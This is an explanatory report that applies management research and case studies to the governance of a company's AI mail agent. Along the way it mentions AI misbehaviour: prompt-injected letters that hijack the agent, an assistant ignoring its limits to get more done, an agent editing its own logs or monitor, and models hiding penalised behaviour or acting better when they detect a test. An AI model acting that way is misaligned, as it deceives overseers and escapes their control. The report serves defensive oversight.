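Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows why the first question matters. Suppose Adeyemi thinks there is a 20% chance that some new style of hostile letter would defeat the agent. If the agent is vulnerable, there is a 5% chance each quarter that someone sends such a letter and staff notice the result. The chance that staff notice no such failure in a quarter is therefore 95% if the agent is vulnerable and 100% if it isn't. After one quarter without a noticed failure, her estimate should be (0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8), or about 19%. After a full year without one, it should still be about 17%.

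Now suppose she hires testers to write such letters, and their test would expose a vulnerable agent 95% of the time. If the agent passes, her estimate should fall to about 1%, which would justify a looser limit far better than a year without complaints.

Before the Challenger accident, NASA had launched 24 shuttle flights without losing a shuttle. By the 3/n bound, that record was compatible with a loss rate as high as one in eight launches. It was even less informative about a launch 17 degrees colder than the engineers' limit.

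The second question is whether anyone could have objected. An organisation that changes a standard openly states the old standard, the new one and the reason for the change, so that critics can challenge the total change and not only the latest step. The mail company's renewals would fail this test, even if each were signed, unless the form also showed the original limit of 20. Anthropic's April risk update fell short to a lesser degree because it softened an earlier warning without explaining why.

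Applied to cases that are already familiar, the two questions give mixed answers.

| Change | Could the evidence have shown the danger? | Was the change open? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NASA flew with more and more O-ring damage | In part: engineers could study the damage, but knew little about cold launches | Reviewers approved each step, but compared it with the last one |
| Anthropic made Auto Mode the default in Claude Code | Yes for commands like those in its study, no for a new attack aimed at the product | Yes, with the results |
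| Utah's pilots let AI systems issue prescriptions before a physician reviews them | Yes for common errors, hardly for rare ones | Yes, with stages set in advance |
| Claude Code users let shell commands run without approval | Rarely, because an uneventful session does not test the rule | No, each user decides alone |

By this test, Anthropic and Utah were mostly learning, though each lacked some evidence that good results on ordinary cases could not provide. The users' standing rules look more like drift. A user who had first tried the agent on a copy of the project with hostile text planted in it would have better grounds for such a rule.

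### What people learn from a lucky escape

Experiments suggest that near misses often reinforce false confidence, even though they reveal a danger before it does any harm. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to read about a mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by chance, and then to rate its project manager. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager whose mission failed.

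In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley told some participants about earlier near misses, then asked all of them to choose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who knew about the near misses were more likely to choose the riskier one.

These participants felt safer after several missions had survived, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley therefore concluded that the participants' behaviour was not well explained as learning that the danger was smaller than they had thought. A manager could quote the right failure rate in a meeting and still take a bigger risk than before. This is a good reason to tie a pause to a count of near misses, as the mail company does, rather than to how worried managers feel.

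Expertise does not seem to prevent the problem. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes later studies in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods or hurricanes after a near miss.

But the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss, which is the subject of *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012). Dillon's *Close encounters* calls a near miss resilient if people see it as a disaster they avoided, and vulnerable if they see it as one that almost happened. People who see a near miss as resilient prepare less for the next hazard. People are more likely to take precautions when the account of the event highlights the harm it nearly caused. The mail company's monthly report could accurately describe the bounced medical letter as "no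 data lost" or as "a stranger would have read a patient's diagnosis, but the mailbox was full", but the second description is much more likely to get the cause fixed.

People may also be less fickle in real life than in experiments. Dillon cites an earlier study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the needless evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to leave. However, a hurricane is an obvious threat that officials and television crews announce, and a hijacked mail agent comes with no such warning.

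Besides misreading near misses, an organisation may not hear about them at all. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes a study of anomalies from two decades of unmanned NASA flights by Peter Madsen, a business professor at Brigham Young University. The study found that near misses were more likely to be reported when NASA put safety ahead of other goals. A falling number of reports may therefore mean that an organisation has become less safe.

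### Pressures that speed the drift

NASA's managers took risks without being ordered to. Vaughan describes a "culture of production" in which cost and schedule mattered alongside engineering, partly because Congress renewed the agency's funding every year. A delay had a definite cost, while the danger from the O-rings was uncertain.

Companies adopting AI report similar pressure from competitors and colleagues. TrendAI, the part of Trend Micro that sells AI security to businesses, surveyed 3,700 business and IT decision-makers in 23 countries. In Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), 67% said they had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called those concerns "extreme" but said the need to keep pace had overridden them. The wording doesn't make clear whether this means one in seven of all respondents (about 530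 people) or of those who felt pressured (about 350). Trend Micro separately reported that the figure was almost one in five among Australian respondents.

This research comes from a vendor, TrendAI, which benefits if buyers believe that security has fallen behind. The question about pressure is also broad, so somebody who felt pushed once and refused would count towards the 67%. The "extreme" group is smaller but more worrying, because its members describe serious objections that were overruled. In the same survey, 31% said they could not properly observe or audit their AI systems. These organisations are unlikely to pass the first of the two questions above, even with a long clean record. About 40% supported a "kill switch" for AI systems, and nearly half were unsure.

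Targets within a company have a similar effect. In an essay also called *Normalization of deviance*, the software engineer Dan Luu describes a common complaint that companies promote people for launching features and for heroic work in emergencies, but not for preventing emergencies. If the head of customer service at the mail company had a target for letters answered per day, every pause would lower the count, and the figures would not show any leak it prevented. Luu describes a large company that reduced the problem when a senior leader ordered better rewards for maintenance work and then kept checking how managers awarded pay and promotions. The rewards never became fully equal, but people could do maintenance work without badly damaging their careers.

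Staff who use unapproved tools also speed the drift, because they skip the review altogether. NASA at least recorded each decision to accept the damage. A company can't compare today's practice with an original standard if nobody set one. Trend Micro says that when management imposes AI and the security team can only react, staff turn to workarounds and more unapproved tools.

Using anonymised data from its platform at large enterprises, Reco, another AI security vendor, found that 80% of AI tools there ran without oversight by the IT department. It also estimated that smaller companies have 414 unapproved tools for every 1,000 employees (Muncaster, 2026, *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*). Reco's business is finding such tools, which gives it a commercial interest in high figures. The count also treats an abandoned grammar checker the same as an agent with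 access to the customer database, and it does not show how many employees use either.

Reco analysed 500 public MCP servers, which are connectors that give an agent access to data and actions, and found that half could run commands directly on the computer. An employee who adds one to a harmless assistant may think of it as installing a plug-in, but may be turning the assistant into an agent that a stranger can use to take over the machine.

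### Signs of drift

Renewals are a good place to look first for signs of habit. An expiry date on an accepted risk protects the company only if someone reassesses the risk before renewing it. If the new entry has the same text as the old one, or its only new argument is that nothing has happened since, the review has probably become a formality. An auditor can check how long each renewal took and when the company last refused or tightened one. A company that has approved 30 exceptions in a row may have chosen them well, but it should be able to describe a request it would turn down.

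Warnings that nobody acts on are another sign. Luu recounts a case from the medical ethicist John Banja in which an anaesthetist switched off a patient's ventilator for an X-ray and did not switch it back on. The patient later died. Somebody had set the operating room alarms to "suspend indefinite", possibly because the staff found the beeping annoying. The mail company can measure what share of its monitor's alerts led anyone to open the letter. If the share is close to zero, the company should fix the monitor so that it raises fewer false alarms.

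Luu also describes a popular software tool for tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Engineers he asked assumed that it reran such a test and reported a failure if any run failed, but companies used it to report a pass if any run passed. This habit is especially dangerous with AI models, whose answers vary from run to run. An agent that obeys a hostile letter half the time has an 87.5% chance of resisting it at least once in three tries. Repeating a safety test until it passes therefore doesn't show that the agent is safe, and the log should show every attempt.

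New employees can often see problems that their colleagues no longer notice, but not for long. Vaughan found that newcomers who object tend to give way once they learn the reasoning and hear that this is how things are done. Luu describes the same pattern in software companies. A newcomer is shocked by a problem, hears that everyone is concerned about it, gets used to it, and gives the next newcomer the same answer. The mail company could ask each new employee, after two weeks, to write down what surprised them about how staff use the agent. "We know about that" is a reasonable reply only if someone can also say who is fixing the problem and by when.

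Reports of incidents may also become milder as they pass up to senior managers. The auditor can check this by comparing the first employee's description of one incident with what Adeyemi eventually read. If "the agent sent a customer's file to a stranger" has become "a minor delivery issue", the risk she accepts when she renews is different from the one her staff see.

After the Columbia accident, NASA set up an engineering centre to go back to the start of the shuttle programme and re-examine recurring anomalies that engineers had judged harmless. Vaughan doubted whether it would have the power to overturn judgements the agency had held for years. The mail company has much less history to review. Once a year, it could give Adeyemi's first record and the current logs to someone who has never signed a renewal, and ask whether they would approve today's agent if the department were proposing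 it for the first time.

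## What management research says about valuable but unreliable performers

Organisations have long relied on people and machines they could not fully trust, because the work was good or nobody else could do it. Ruth Adeyemi can use research on these cases to learn things that AI agents have not been around long enough to show, such as how much harm a productive rule-breaker does over several years. AI agents differ from employees, so she needs to check which findings apply to them.

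### Productive workers who cost more than they earn

In *Toxic Workers*, Housman and Minor (2015) studied more than 50,000 workers at 11 firms. According to HR Dive, the workers all held hourly, front-line service jobs, and the data included tests they had taken as applicants. Housman and Minor counted workers as toxic if their employer dismissed them for serious misconduct, such as fraud or harassment. About 5% eventually lost their jobs this way, Human Resources Online reported.

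A worker in the top 1% for productivity saved the employer an estimated $5,303 through higher output, while avoiding a toxic hire saved $12,489, according to the Harvard Gazette (2015). The second figure is the cost of replacing colleagues who leave because of the toxic worker, and excludes lawsuits, regulators' penalties and damage to morale. If the two estimates can be combined, a top performer who is also toxic leaves the firm $7,186 worse off than an average, harmless worker.

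Managers may struggle to spot toxic workers because they often look more productive than their colleagues. Palmquist explains in *One Bad Apple Spoils the Company* that they get more done, but not to a higher standard. A manager who ranks staff by output will therefore tend to keep them.

The estimates come from jobs where even an outstanding worker adds only a few thousand dollars. An outstanding surgeon or engineer could be worth far more, so the ratio of roughly two to one is not a general rule. The study also missed toxic workers whom nobody caught, and some colleagues may have left for other reasons, such as a bad manager who tolerated the misconduct.

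The mail company can't use the $12,489 figure, but it can copy the method of counting costs that fall on other people. The agent's tally of answered letters doesn't include the hours staff spend apologising for some of its replies. When the company compares two models, it should count only the tasks each one completes within its permissions. Otherwise, it may pick the model that gets more done by ignoring limits, as the gym assistant did.

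Toxic workers tended to say they believed strongly in following rules, according to HR Dive's summary. A model's assurance that it will respect a limit is similarly poor evidence that it will. Testing the model on a task where breaking the limit would help it finish gives much better evidence.

### Traders whose profits discouraged questions

Two banks lost heavily because of traders who seemed profitable but broke the rules. Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings' futures business in Singapore in 1992 and began hiding unauthorised trades almost immediately. The bank collapsed in February 1995, and Kenneth Clarke, the British finance minister, summarised the official inquiry for Parliament that July (Hansard, 1995). Jérôme Kerviel hid huge bets on share prices at the French bank Société Générale until January 2008. The bank's own inspectors investigated him for its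 report *Mission Green* (2008).

| | Barings | Société Générale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profits that nobody examined | Very high profits from trading that was supposed to be free of risk | €25m declared in 2007 from trading that had really earned about €3m |
| Money that nobody traced | More than £300m apparently lent to clients who had put up about £31m in collateral | An excess of €1.3bn in cash around New Year 2008 |
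| Gap in supervision | Nobody accepted responsibility for Leeson during 1994 | Kerviel had no direct manager from January to April 2007 |
| Warning without effect | Internal auditors said Leeson should not control his own paperwork | The exchange wrote to the bank about Kerviel's trades |
| Final loss | £827m | €4.9bn |

Barings' managers believed that Leeson was profiting from arbitrage, buying something in one market and selling it at a slightly higher price in another. Competitors normally eliminate such price gaps quickly, so arbitrage rarely produces large, lasting profits without risk. The inquiry concluded that managers should have regarded the profits as abnormal long before the collapse.

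Leeson could hide his losses partly because he also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for his trades. According to The Independent, the auditors warned in August 1994 that he should immediately stop supervising the accounts, and senior managers discussed the matter from October without acting. His losses had passed £200m by the end of that year and reached £827m eight weeks later. If Barings had taken the back office away from him in 1994 and found the losses then, it might have lost about a quarter as much.

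At Société Générale, Kerviel's manager tolerated his smaller bets outside his assignment. In July 2005 the manager found an unauthorised position of about €10m and reprimanded Kerviel informally, but missed the fictitious trades that had been hiding it. When the manager left in 2007, Kerviel approved some of his own monthly earnings. The bank's controls raised 93 alerts about his trades, but staff accepted his explanations too readily, according to Risk.net's *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*. He supported some of those explanations with forged emails.

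Société Générale had an interest in blaming one dishonest trader, although its inspectors also criticised his managers in detail. Both cases, like the shuttle accidents, are famous because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often a profitable rule-breaker causes a disaster.

The most useful lesson for AI agents is to investigate unexpected success as well as failure. If the mail agent suddenly settles complaints in half the time, someone should read 50 of its replies, because it may be promising refunds that nobody approved. The company also needs to keep the agent away from the records used to check it. Leeson controlled his own paperwork, and an agent that can edit its logs or its monitor has the same advantage. Barings' London office sent money to Singapore without independently checking why Leeson needed it, and staff make a similar mistake if they grant an agent every permission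 it requests.

### Informants whom the FBI allows to break the law

Some organisations knowingly use untrustworthy sources. The FBI depends on informants inside criminal groups, many of whom are criminals themselves. The US Justice Department lets the FBI authorise some of their crimes in advance, under the Attorney General's guidelines. In December 2020 the Attorney General approved a revised version, which the FBI executive Stephen Laycock had recommended in *Proposed Revisions To The Attorney General Guidelines* (2020).

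An FBI informant may commit a serious crime, such as a large drug deal, only if the head of the FBI field office and a chief federal prosecutor both approve it in writing beforehand. They must find that the crime is necessary to obtain essential evidence or prevent serious harm, and that its benefits outweigh its risks. They must also consider whether the informant might exceed the permission and whether the FBI can monitor the informant closely enough. The permission must be as narrow as reasonable and normally lasts at most 90 days. It cannot cover violence except in self-defence.

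The informant signs written instructions in front of a witness. Agents must suspend the permission immediately if they can no longer monitor the informant, even if the informant has done nothing wrong, and must revoke it if the informant breaks the terms. Any significant expansion of the permission needs a new approval.

An earlier version of these rules had the same core requirements, but FBI agents often broke them. The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (OIG), read 120 informant files from 12 field offices for its report *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005).

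| Requirement | Files it applied to | Files that fell short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A complete first report on the informant's suitability | 44 | 15 (34%) |
| Instructions to the informant, given on time | 120 | 59 (49%) |
| Yearly reviews of suitability | 96 | 74 (77%) |
| Proper authorisation of crimes | 25 | 15 (60%) |
| Proper notice to prosecutors of unauthorised crimes | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| Any of the requirements tested | 120 | 104 (87%) |

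The 87% figure needs careful reading because the OIG deliberately included many higher-risk informants and counted a file even if its only breach was a single late form. The FBI called the breaches "administrative non-compliance", which fairly describes a late form but not the five files in which supervisors had approved crimes retroactively, or the two cases in which nobody told prosecutors about an unauthorised crime.

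The case of the Boston gang leader James "Whitey" Bulger shows why these rules exist. Prosecutors charged him with 19 murders committed while he was an FBI informant, and in 2013 a jury found that he had taken part in 11 of them. A federal court had earlier found that an FBI manager in Boston considered only how productive the informant was, not the crimes he might be committing.

The OIG attributed the poor compliance to poor training, weak supervision and a lack of standard forms. Agents blamed the paperwork, but the OIG disagreed because 10 of the 12 field office heads told it that the rules were workable. In half of the offices, the office's own form for the first report left out at least one required question. Some FBI staff also feared that agents would run informants off the books to avoid the procedure, much as office workers use AI tools that their employer has not approved.

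The FBI did much better with its undercover operations, where DOJ OIG found comparatively few breaches and generally effective oversight. Undercover agents had a field manual, which the informant programme lacked. The comparison shows that the FBI could follow demanding rules, but it doesn't prove that better support would have fixed the informant programme, because undercover agents, unlike informants, are FBI employees.

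Fourteen years later, the watchdog found some of the same problems. The FBI had a backlog of informants who had worked for it for more than five years without the required review (DOJ OIG, 2019). Reviewers also said managers had discouraged them from writing down their conclusions. The 2020 guidelines replaced a committee's review of long-term informants with a random sample of informants. The sample may catch problems with newer informants, but a long-serving one could now go years without a committee review.

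The mail company could copy the rule on monitoring. If its monitor goes down, the agent should stop sending letters until the monitor is back, even if the agent's record is clean. Software can enforce such a rule better than the FBI can. The agent's access can expire automatically on 1 March, whereas an informant whose permission has lapsed can still buy drugs. But software enforces only the conditions somebody has put into it, so a form with a missing question would be as damaging at the mail company as it was at the FBI.

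### People who abandon a machine after seeing it err

Staff can also be too quick to give up on a useful machine. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey ran five experiments on this for *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, such as how well business students would perform, or watched a person do the same task, or both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the model at work, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person.

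In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers told participants that a model's forecasts of students' test results were wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. Participants were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and they made better forecasts as a result. The size of the adjustment allowed (up to 2, 5 or 10 points) hardly mattered, so people apparently wanted only a little control.

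These findings seem to conflict with the studies in which people approved dangerous commands without much thought, probably because people react strongly to errors they notice and hardly at all to errors they don't. The mail company's staff might stop trusting the agent over a clumsy apology but continue to trust it during a leak they hadn't noticed. If the company went back to using only clerks because of the apology, its expected loss would rise by about $199,000 a year.

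Letting staff edit drafts would probably make them more willing to use the agent, and it would improve some letters. It could also reassure them too much. A two-point adjustment can barely reduce an error of 17.5 points, and a better-worded letter can still go to the wrong person. The company should also give staff controls over the serious risks, such as the power to block a recipient.

Abandoning a machine after one error can also be more sensible than it was in these experiments. A forecasting model is bound to miss sometimes, and one miss is little help in predicting the next. But a successful prompt injection reveals an attack that works and that the attacker can repeat. An organisation therefore has good reason to pause the agent after one hijacked letter, though not after one that is merely awkward.

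### Whether good management can prevent accidents

Better decisions about one agent may not be enough if the whole system is prone to accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people manage them. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled, so each step quickly triggers the next and leaves little time to intervene.

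Perrow developed the idea from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators believed the valve was shut, misjudged how much water was in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. Adding safeguards does not necessarily solve the problem, because each one is another part that can fail or mislead.

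Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic. In the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and other organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, which researchers call high-reliability organisations. Carrier crews trained constantly, looked for small failures and let the person with the most relevant knowledge take charge in an emergency. Even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations.

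The two views make different predictions about AI agents. If Perrow is right, companies that connect many agents will have accidents nobody foresaw, even if their managers are excellent. Forty agents that can all send one another requests form 780 pairs, and a company can't test every way they might interact. If the Berkeley group is right, companies that use the same agents should have very different accident rates, depending on how well they train staff, report near misses and rehearse emergencies.

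Neither theory has been easy to disprove. Perrow offered no precise measure of complexity or coupling, so critics can say he explains accidents only after they happen. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, which might have been due to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons, which had never had an accidental detonation. He found many alarming near misses, including some that safety measures had helped to cause, and concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better.

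There is little evidence on AI agents, but some of it also supports Perrow. When researchers protected each agent in a team with CaMeL, all the remaining successful attacks occurred where one agent passed work to another. The carriers also had equipment that changed slowly and crews that practised with it for years. A company whose supplier replaces the model every few months has little time to gain that experience.

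Both theories support giving people time to react. The mail company's ten-minute hold on outgoing letters loosens the coupling, and its limit of 20 an hour keeps one mistake from quickly becoming hundreds. Reports of near misses help staff notice small failures before the normalisation of deviance sets in. With these measures, a single mail agent is neither very complex nor tightly coupled, and careful management has a good chance of working.

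The theories differ most over systems where one accident would be catastrophic. Perrow thought society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, because no management could make them safe enough. The same reasoning would rule out a network of agents that could shut down a power grid within seconds. A supporter of high-reliability methods might allow such a network after years of practice, but nobody has that much experience with agents yet.

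### Where the comparison with employees fails

Several of these lessons come from people, and AI agents differ from people most clearly in how punishment affects them. Leeson went to prison, which may have deterred other traders, and an employee who fears dismissal has a reason to behave. Switching off an agent stops its mistakes but does not deter its other copies. Developers can train a model to avoid behaviour that they penalise, but the model may learn to hide it instead. Incentives still work on the people around the agent, so the mail company could write a penalty for undisclosed flaws into its supplier's contract and make sure that no manager earns a bonus for the number of letters answered regardless of the harm.

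Companies can examine an agent much more thoroughly than a job applicant. They can give it the same hostile letter 1,000 times, or tempt it to break a rule in a simulation where nobody gets hurt. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at different points in a break-in to see what would have changed its behaviour. Barings could not have done the same with Leeson's conduct in 1994. Companies can therefore rely more on testing to judge an agent, where they would use references and interviews to judge a person, although a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

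An employee's long record is more informative than an AI agent's because the employee remains the same person, whereas a supplier can replace the agent's model over a weekend. Housman and Minor found that turning a toxic worker into an average one was worth as much as not hiring them. That change is hard to make in a person, but a developer can retrain a model and send the improved version to every customer. However, retraining may introduce a new flaw that reaches all of them just as quickly.

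A second opinion is also less useful when it comes from another copy of the same model. A colleague might have questioned Leeson's figures, but a second copy may accept the same false explanation.

Speed weakens the controls that managers know best. Barings had months to act on its auditors' warning, but Knight Capital had 45 minutes to stop its faulty software. A monthly review or a private conversation with the person responsible comes too late for an agent that handles 800 letters a day, so its limits have to work automatically.

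The lessons that still apply to an AI agent are those that do not depend on the performer's fear, honesty or loyalty. The mail company should still count the harm the agent causes others, investigate surprising success, grant narrow permissions that expire, and keep the agent away from its own records. It should put less weight than an employer would on reprimands, promises and years of good service. Somebody also has to answer for what the agent does. At Barings, no manager accepted responsibility for Leeson during 1994, but Leeson could still stand trial. An agent cannot stand trial, so if Adeyemi's name were missing from the record, there might be nobody to hold responsible.
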